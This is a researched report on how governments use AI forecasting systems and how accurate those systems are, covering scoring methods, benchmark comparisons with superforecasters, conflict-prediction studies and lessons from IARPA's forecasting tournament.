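# Risks of Governments Relying on AI Forecasters for Strategic Decisions

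## What AI forecasters are and how governments use them

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually equipped with search tools and run through a fixed procedure, that estimates the probability of future events. A user enters a question, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until March, and gets back a probability, a written explanation and a list of sources. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell specialised forecasters. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer the same questions but do less research. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) judged that the specialised systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that the general models are about six months behind.

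Governments need forecasts because they have to act before they know what will happen. Martin's *ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a rival's deliberations, so they leave the observing and "sense-making" to an intelligence service that can find out more. When the service uses an AI forecaster, it delegates in turn to software. The stakes are highest in strategic decisions, meaning government choices with large, lasting and hard-to-reverse effects, such as those about deployments, alliances or sanctions.

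### One forecast, step by step

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one forecast in some detail. Its author wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end colds and other respiratory infections would succeed. Because "succeed" is too vague to score, the author instead asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. A usable question needs an event, a date and an agreed way to tell whether the event happened.

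FutureSearch's system then began its research. Products like this one run a general model inside a "scaffold", a program that gives the model a long series of prompts and tools and controls when it starts subagents. Subagents are further instances of the model, each assigned part of the search. Two minutes in, the system had started three subagents and gone through 16 websites. It was looking into whether an air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes.

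The system used much of what it gathered to set a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. More than 200 viruses cause the common cold, and fifty years of work on vaccines against it have failed. Even during the Covid lockdowns, infections with rhinovirus, the most familiar of these viruses, fell only modestly and then rebounded. The system then considered the details of this case. The project's own roadmap put products at least five to seven years away, on a budget of under $500 million. People seldom keep up a daily nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. The United States does not routinely count colds, so even if they really fell by half, that might be hard to show. The project would have to overcome all of these obstacles, which makes success much less likely. If four independent steps each had an even chance, the chance of all four succeeding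 would be about 6%.

After the research step, many forecasting systems run the model several times on the same question and combine the answers. A language model generates text partly by random sampling, so it may give 5% on one run, 7% on the next and 12% on a third. Pooling the runs reduces this random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the runs share. The plain average here is 8% and the median is 7%, while averaging the log-odds, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100%, yields about 7.5%. If error is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the error of the plain average equals the average error of the runs minus the variance among them, so the plain average is, on average, at least as accurate as a run picked at random.

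The answer on colds was 7%, with 212 sources, and it took five minutes and cost $8. The essay's author put the same question to Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster (someone who ranks among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments), who gave 5 to 10% depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is reassuring about the procedure but is weaker evidence about colds, since all three forecasts drew on much the same public record and 2040 is fourteen years away.

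### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast of 7% is almost impossible to grade, because if the event doesn't happen, 1% or 30% would have looked reasonable too. With many forecasts, evaluators can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

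A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases, though. In a hypothetical set of 100 border disputes, 40 turn violent within a year. Forecaster A knows only the overall rate and is well calibrated just by answering 40% every time. Forecaster B has studied each dispute and can separate a quieter half from a more dangerous half.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Disputes | Turned violent | Brier score |
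|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.24 |
| B, quieter half | 10% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 0.09 |
| B, dangerous half | 70% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.21 |
| B, all disputes | 10% or 70% | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.15 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only B could help a minister who has enough peacekeepers for half the borders. The Brier score in the last column reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. In B's dangerous half, each of the 35 disputes that turned violent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and each of the 15 that stayed quiet scores 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so A's perfect calibration is worth very little.

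The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to shade the truth. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)²; otherwise the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term before it is zero only when p = q. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90%, and 0.30 for reporting a flat "yes" (100%). Under a proper scoring rule such as this one, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the event.

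A buyer may hear a system's accuracy described as a simple count of correct predictions. For example, the chief executive of Rhombus Power, which sells predictive software to the US military, claimed that about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions its system made in 2023 were accurate, or 78%, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department*. This figure means little without the list of questions. If the events happen one time in ten, a system that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. A count also gives a correct prediction the same credit whether the system assigned it a probability of 51% or 99%. A buyer needs a proper score, compared with the score of a rival or the base rate on the same questions.

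### Government use on the public record

The CIA has made the most far-reaching public claims about its use of AI. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, deputy director Michael Ellis said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human took part in the writing. The difference matters because AI drafting is only a convenience if an analyst checks the result, but a report no analyst has touched shifts the judgement from the analyst to the AI. Neither outlet says what the report was about, who read it, or whether it contained a forecast.

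Other confirmed uses mostly concern the present or the next few hours, rather than longer-range questions such as the probability of a war next year. *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* (Harper, 2026) describes a deal running to June 2031 for software that scans public information, detects events as they develop and sends alerts to military users. In its announcement, the Pentagon referred to "indications and warnings on global events". The vendor advertises predictions of how an event may unfold "over the coming hours". NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO's headquarters had used the system in exercises to improve situational awareness and the decision cycle.

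Rhombus Power comes closer to strategic forecasting, but its record is in dispute. The company told buyers that its platform had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China–India border, and its chief executive said it had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". It holds a US defence contract worth up to $200 million. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an October 2026 investigation by the news division of POGO, a Washington watchdog group, concluded that the firm often failed to deliver what it had advertised. The investigation drew on emails, military assessments and accounts from former employees. A former vice president has also sued, alleging among other things that the company mishandled classified information to make its products seem more capable than they were. A company spokesperson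 replied that an outside law firm had found nothing to support those allegations.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) nonetheless cites Rhombus's "reportedly accurate" predictions of the invasion of Ukraine as a sign of what AI could do, alongside Raven Sentry, a US military tool for predicting Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. One of the two organisations behind the study is the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington non-profit. It announced in the same month that Rhombus, whose products it calls "predictive decision support", would be lead sponsor of its 2025 exhibition (SCSP, 2025). The sponsorship does not make the claim false, but nobody can score a prediction when its maker reports the success afterwards and leaves out the other dates and places the system flagged.

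In 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship after an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. Officials called off the operation when they learned that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the account from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. Two of them said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which also reports officials' complaints that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. Although the chatbot was not making a forecast, one analyst's use of it nearly led to an armed boarding, and a probability from an AI forecaster could reach decision-makers the same way.

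### Plans and official studies

The CIA's "AI co-workers" are still at the planning stage. Semafor reports that Ellis expects them in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He promised that they "won't do the thinking" for analysts, but Defense One reports that the tasks he listed include drafting key judgments, where an intelligence assessment usually puts its estimates of likelihood. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said in a speech covered in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Some proposals that are not policy go further. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, for example, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, argues for rebuilding the craft of intelligence around generative AI.

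The Pentagon's plan may matter more for forecasting, although it does not mention the subject by name. The Jerusalem Post reports that, under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at all classification levels. Anyone with access to such a model can ask it for the probability of a coup, even if their ministry has not bought a forecasting system.

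Official studies are more cautious than the speeches. Balakrishnan and her co-authors, writing in April 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no AI system that could "reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints". They also found that agencies used some AI tools for narrow purposes but had not adopted them on a large scale. Part of this is out of date, since the forecasters of late 2026 are much better than anything they could examine, but the two obstacles they identified are less dated. The first is that wars and coups are rare and the data on them is patchy. The second is that much depends on individuals whose choices may be impulsive, like the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. They recommended that governments first repair their data, then build a set of models whose outputs analysts would compare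 as data points rather than treat as finished intelligence, and finally build a full simulation of geopolitical risk.

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned a study of how to present AI-derived intelligence to decision-makers. For the study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed officials, held focus groups and ran a tabletop exercise with senior civil servants. They argue that refusing to use AI is also risky, because analysts may miss patterns in material too large to read. They found that decision-makers had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes, and were more willing to trust an AI finding when a non-AI source corroborated it. This caution is sensible, but it is a problem for strategic forecasting, which often needs to predict what an action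 would cause.

There is no confirmed public case in which a probability from an AI forecaster decided a deployment, an alliance or a sanctions package, though a government that had relied on one would have little reason to disclose it. The confirmed uses are alerting, drafting and some contested prediction software. Informal use is likely to come first. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that a team of human superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and it predicts that defence analysts will start quoting AI forecasts in their slides. At $8 a question, a staff officer can do this without asking for approval.

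### What sets strategic questions apart

AI forecasters earned their reputation on questions such as who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within the year. The same essay, though enthusiastic, doubts that the skill carries over to long-term and very strange events. Its author asked two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. The author's own movement was putting its money and energy into that treaty. The author decided that the question lay outside what the systems are good at, and admitted that this looked bad. We can't tell whether this was sound judgement or special pleading, because the systems have no track record on such questions.

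Strategic forecasters are hard to evaluate, partly because there are few strategic questions to test them on. Suppose a system gives each of ten unrelated crises a 10% chance of happening within a decade, and none of them happens. The chance of that result was 35% if the 10% estimates were right, and 11% if the true figure was 20%. Ten years of results would therefore barely distinguish a good forecaster from one that had underestimated the risk by half. Strategic questions also take a long time to settle. By the time a forecast about 2040 can be scored, the model that made it will be long out of use.

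People also disagree about what happened. Even with the question about colds, people could argue over whether the total number of colds must halve or only the number of people who catch one. It is far harder to settle whether sanctions "worked", and the officials best placed to judge are often the ones who imposed them.

A decision based on a forecast can also change the outcome, which makes the forecast hard to evaluate. Suppose a minister reads that an attack has a 60% chance, reinforces the border, and no attack comes. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and led the minister to prevent the attack. The Brier score is the same in either case. The minister needed two probabilities, one with the reinforcements and one without, but only one of them can be scored against what happened.

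## How accurate AI forecasters are on questions that resolve within months

Questions that resolve within weeks or months avoid most of these difficulties, because evaluators can ask hundreds of them and score the answers soon afterwards. Two public contests use such questions to compare AI forecasters with skilled humans. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues 500 new questions every two weeks. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs FutureEval, in which AI bots compete with ten of the platform's best human forecasters. In both contests, the leading AI systems had become roughly as accurate as the humans by the summer of 2026. How useful this accuracy is to a government depends largely on what information the AI had and what the questions were about.

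### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and public data series, including share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence. The other half, "market questions", come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways, because dataset questions reward looking up data and calculating base rates, both of which language models do well.

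The claim that AI has caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute compared the system's score with the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute therefore found no statistically significant difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equally accurate. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI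 to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The leaderboard reports accuracy as a "Brier Index", which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. In the original human round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, which is an index of about 69, and the general public's score was 0.121, which is an index of 65 (ForecastBench, 2025).

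An index of 69 corresponds to a score of (1 − 0.69)² = 0.096, which a forecaster would get by giving 69% to every event that happens and 31% to every event that doesn't. That forecaster would be on the right side of 50% every time, so the index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. For comparison, forecaster B in the border-dispute example, who could tell quiet disputes from dangerous ones, has an index of 61, and forecaster A, who knew only the overall rate, has 51.

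The index also depends on how uncertain the questions are. Someone who knew the exact chance of every event would average about 78 on events with a 5% chance, but only 54 on events with a 30% chance. A high index may therefore reflect easy questions as well as skill. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty, but a minister still can't judge from an adjusted index of 69 how far to trust a forecast about a crisis whose outcome is highly uncertain.

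### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, is the most persistent critic of the parity claim. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* names governments, NGOs and companies as customers, so it has an obvious interest in the answer. But its main objection rests on facts that the institute acknowledges. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, also from July 2026, points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss each question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

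The AI systems have also answered different questions from the humans. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of ForecastBench's data, 39 superforecasters took part on one day, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. Some AI entrants have answered thousands, all from other rounds. To make the scores comparable, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's. The superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 questions and the market had 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. ForecastBench then adds back the market's average error across the whole pool of questions to turn this into an index.

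As a result, the published index can change even when the forecasts have not. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, Dominus found, the superforecasters stood at 75.6 and Cassi's newer system at 76.6. The superforecasters' index fell because harder questions had entered the pool and lowered everyone's index, not because their forecasting had got worse. It would therefore be a mistake for a government to compare one supplier's score from spring with a rival's from autumn.

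Some superforecasters also point out that ForecastBench tests many AI systems every fortnight, so a system will eventually beat the human mark "by chance", as one of them put it in a survey that Good Judgment quotes. Cassi's place at the top is therefore weaker evidence than if Cassi's had been the only entry.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. That round would provide a more recent baseline, but it would show what superforecasters can do as a team only if the institute let them work together.

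### Humans and bots on the same questions

FutureEval is the better test of whether AI forecasters match humans because it compares bots with current human forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the design. Ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their records on the platform, had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, without access to the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot was selected for being lucky on these 99. It then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

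The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots give an event 50%, the Pros give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. A score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figures in the series.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? |
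|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer score of −0.26 is a tiny gap, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 0.3% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms (for example, 49.9% instead of 50%). With a p-value of 0.935, it is no evidence that either side was better. Nearly all of the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and the further change over the summer was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the spring results, −4.9 to 2.4, is consistent with a modest human lead but rules out one as large as in 2025. Good Judgment's remark in July that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin" was out of date once Metaculus published these results.

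In the summer, four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus's open tournaments show a similar trend. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such agents, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

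Parity holds only for a few selected systems. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer contest, the team scored −12.08, about as badly as the ten best bots had done in 2024. In the earlier spring contest, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did progressively worse until the score levelled off at about 50 members. Weaker bots pull the median away from the good forecasts, and pooling does not correct mistakes the bots share.

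Accuracy also depends on the system built around the model. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which run a news search, give a model the same 30-line prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of them used to finish near the top, but in spring 2026 it came 18th of 173. An official who types a question into a general chatbot is using something closer to these simple bots than to the bots that matched the Pros.

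### The price on the screen

For market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the source market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. The human forecasters in 2024 had the price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A system can score well by repeating the market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

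Dominus compares entrants' forecasts with market prices. Of the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entrants will look good by luck. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that entrants saw, but the test uses the price on the day the forecast was due. That price was ten days more recent and somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so the test is harsher than the description suggests.

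A fairer comparison is with someone who copies the older price. Dominus calculated that this copier would have had an index score of 70.9 in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that, although this count ignores sampling error. Superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than the copier, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher.

These two were also the only entrants to pass a test against the market without the correction for multiple tests, with p-values of 0.017 for the superforecasters and 0.004 for Cassi. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair because others had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had scored well on largely the same data. Cassi may well beat the market, but new questions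 would test this much better.

An AI forecaster can match superforecasters without adding any information to the market price. If both copied the market price on every question, their scores would be identical, but a minister who could look up the price would learn nothing from either.

It is also possible to score worse than the market and still add something to it. Let M and A be the Brier scores of the market and the AI, and let C be the average product of their errors. If an analyst averages the two forecasts, the Brier score of the result is

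(M + A + 2C) / 4.

Suppose the market's forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.084 and the AI's have one of 0.100. The AI is less accurate, but the average of the two forecasts still beats the market if the mean product of their errors is below about 0.076. If the AI only copies the market price, averaging gains nothing. An AI forecaster that is less accurate than the market can therefore still be useful, and a government buying one should compare the accuracy of the market and the AI combined with that of the market alone.

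Many strategic questions have no active market whose price an AI forecaster could copy. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models, which have simpler tools than the leading entrants, on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus found that their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. The best systems do their own research and would surely lose less accuracy without the price, but their results on ForecastBench's market questions can't show how much less. FutureEval is more reassuring because it hid the Pros' forecasts, although a bot that searches the web may still find a market price on the same event.

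Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that shows this dependence on the market. The newspaper retrospectively compared forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 from an AI system, the market and superforecasters, with controls to stop the AI from using knowledge of the outcomes. The AI did about as well as the market, and in its explanation for April 2026 it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". In September 2025 the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, which did happen, while the market put the probability in the low 90s percent. One correct forecast is little evidence of who is better, but the AI's explanations make it clear that much of its accuracy came from the market.

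Most of the market questions on ForecastBench are also less uncertain than a typical crisis. Dominus found that half of them had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters did best relative to the market on the uncertain questions, where they had more to add. The overall score doesn't show this because the nearly settled questions dominate it.

### Conflict questions

The headline scores pool wars with share prices, car deliveries and sport, so they do not measure how well AI forecasts conflict. There is much less evidence on conflict alone, and it comes mostly from older models. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict in each 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level. Neither model could search, and in the main experiment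 they received only the name of the country and the dates.

Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. The two models made opposite errors at the two ends of this range. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least covered countries, which include Myanmar, Somalia and South Sudan. Escalation followed in 53 of them, so about three in four of its warnings were false. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four most covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland). It was right in 115 of them (96%) but missed all five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel in October 2023. Five escalations are weak evidence about heavily covered countries in general. Coverage also does not fully explain the errors, since both models missed all eight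 escalations in Lebanon and all six in Colombia, which had middling coverage.

Nemkova concludes that the models "categorize" conflicts instead of forecasting them, but the study's design made this hard to avoid. A model given only a country's name and a date has little basis for answering differently in May than in June, particularly for months after its training data ends. The study compared the models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that was given recent deaths and whether they were rising, but not the country. On a measure that balances missed escalations against false alarms, the regression scored 0.40, against 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o. But it still made many errors in the thinly covered countries, where it caught 34 of the 53 escalations and raised 83 false alarms.

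A second experiment suggests that better data may not fix the problem. Nemkova gave the models the number of violent events in each of the three preceding months, and their overall scores fell. GPT-4o caught only 8 of the 53 escalations in the thinly covered countries, down from 32, though it now caught 3 of the 5 in the heavily covered ones. The models still had less information than the regression, since they saw counts of events but had to predict deaths. Current systems that search and reason at length may do far better, but someone has to test them on the same countries before a government relies on them there. English-language searches will also find the least information in the places where Llama raised false alarms every month.

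Older models without search did poorly on a broader set of questions too. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, the newest from late 2025, on 3,000 Polymarket questions without search or market prices. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, while always forecasting the overall base rate would have scored 0.216. Only 34 of these later questions concerned geopolitics. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, close to the score for answering 50% every time. Such a large difference between two versions of the same model is a good reason not to choose a conflict forecaster based on a few dozen questions.

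The war that began in the Middle East in February 2026 let researchers test models on real news with no risk that the outcome was in the models' training data. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave leading models the reporting available at 11 moments in the first days of the war and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check. The models' reasoning was more reliable on economics and logistics, such as the effects of attacks on oil facilities, than on political signals among many governments. Some models predicted escalation before the fighting started. After it started, the models at first tended to predict that the war would be contained quickly, and they shifted towards predicting a longer, regional conflict only as more news came in.

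## What prediction markets and expert panels have taught intelligence agencies

Governments had access to accurate probability forecasts well before AI forecasters existed. Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies paid for a public forecasting tournament and ran a prediction market on their own classified network. Both did well by the standards of the time, but hardly any of their forecasts appeared in finished intelligence reports. Researchers also learned from the two projects how to combine many people's forecasts into one, and AI forecasting systems now combine forecasts from multiple runs in similar ways.

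### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* traces its creation in 2006 to the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA had research teams compete to get the best forecasts from "prediction polls", in which participants state a probability for each event. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea.

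According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), IARPA ranked the teams by Brier scores accumulated over time as well as across questions, which rewarded being right early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A team that moves from 50% to 90% after ten days averages 0.034, while one that does so after 60 days averages 0.154.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites reports by the project's members that they beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and their university rivals by 30 to 70%. IARPA dropped the other teams after two years, according to Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. The project's best methods also gave the correct outcome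 a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Like Rhombus Power's 78%, this figure is hard to judge without the list of questions.

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) attributes the project's success to training, teamwork and an algorithm that identified the best forecasters and gave them more weight. The training taught people to use base rates and watch for common biases. The headline margins reflect everything the project did at once, so it is hard to tell from them how much the training contributed. The figures for teams and selection are clearer. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the unorganised crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. If each figure is a reduction in the Brier score, the superforecaster teams'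 score was 39 to 50% lower than the crowd's (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 is about 0.50).

The project put the top 2% of each year's forecasters into elite teams, and these people became more accurate. Luck alone would not produce this gain, because people who do well by luck one year fall back towards the average the next. Part of the gain may have come from their new teammates.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) summarises a review that ranked the signs of a good forecaster. A person's record on earlier questions came first and measures of expertise, such as knowledge tests, came last, which is uncomfortable for an agency that hires specialists.

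### How to pool forecasts

A simple average gives equal weight to careful and careless forecasters. The Good Judgment Project discarded old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then moved the combined forecast further from 50%.

Martin rebuilt a version of this procedure, following a method Atanasov and colleagues published in 2017, and applied it to 694,442 of the project's forecasts on 303 questions. For each question, it keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts. It gives each person a score between 0.1 and 1 for past accuracy and another for how often they update, then multiplies the two to get that person's weight. If someone with a weight of 1 says 80% and someone with a weight of 0.1 says 40%, the weighted average is 76%, while the simple average is 60%.

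The final step, called extremizing, works on log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. One common version of the formula is

logit(p*) = a × mean logit(p),

where p* is the pooled forecast and a is a constant greater than 1. Suppose five forecasters all say 70%. The logit of 70% is 0.85, doubling it gives 1.69, and converting back gives a pooled forecast of about 85%. With the milder a = 1.5 that Martin used, the answer is 78%.

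Five people who each say 70% can together justify a forecast of 85% if each has seen different evidence. Suppose that all five began at 50% and that each then learned one independent fact that moved them to 70%. Someone who knew all five facts would raise the odds of 7 to 3 to the fifth power and arrive at 98.6%, which corresponds to a = 5. If all five had instead learned the same fact from the same cable, the right answer would be 70%, or a = 1. Choosing a = 2, which gives 85%, therefore assumes that the five people have about as much evidence as two independent forecasters. Five runs of one language model given the same articles may have barely more than one forecaster's worth.

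Extremizing also assumes that 50% is the natural starting point, which is wrong for rare events such as coups. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence each say 30%. Each has found something that nearly quadruples the odds, so together their evidence supports a forecast of about 62%. The formula with a = 2 would instead lower 30% to 16%, because 30% is below 50%. A safer version measures the distance from the base rate, b:

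logit(p*) = logit(b) + a × (mean logit(p) − logit(b)).

Even then, the constant has to come from past questions of a similar kind. Under the Brier score, moving from 70% to 85% improves the expected result only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time. Martin's pooled forecast scored 0.985 out of 1 on AUC, which measures only whether events that happened got higher probabilities than events that did not. Extremizing leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged, so this score is no evidence for it.

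### Market prices and polls

A prediction market weights forecasts through trade. If a share pays $1 when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date, and it sells for $0.60, the price implies a chance of about 60%. Anyone who believes the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, and more confident traders can stake more. A poll has no such mechanism, but its organisers can see every forecast and reweight them afterwards.

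The Good Judgment Project's figures suggest that a market beats ordinary teams but loses to superforecaster teams. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from a research consultancy, likewise concludes that well-pooled polls do better than current markets, which have little money, few trades and a narrow group of participants. It expresses less confidence that this would hold in a busy market with large stakes.

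Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on government forecasting, pointed out in the discussion below the review that a classified prediction market can admit only a few people. Its operators therefore need software that will trade when nobody else will. A market with few traders may also be easier for one of them to manipulate. For an agency with a few hundred regular participants, a poll is probably better than a market.

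### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secrets by 30%?

The best-known claim about the tournament is that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had classified information. An early source is *More Chatter Than Needed*, a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, who relied on someone involved in the project.

technicalities and colleagues traced the usual evidence for it to an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and others. Goldstein compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence agencies' own prediction market on 139 questions. The project's best method had an average daily Brier score of 0.15 and the market had 0.23, so the project's error was about 35% lower. The gap is real, but the comparison was not between superforecasters and analysts. The winning method pooled thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters.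 The reviewers had themselves written "superforecasters" at first, and corrected it after a reader objected. Good Judgment later confirmed to them that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

The method of pooling also explains part of the gap. The project's own market, made up of members of the public, did about as well as the analysts' market, while the plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than either. Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results of about 20 pooling methods, although several others came within 2% of it.

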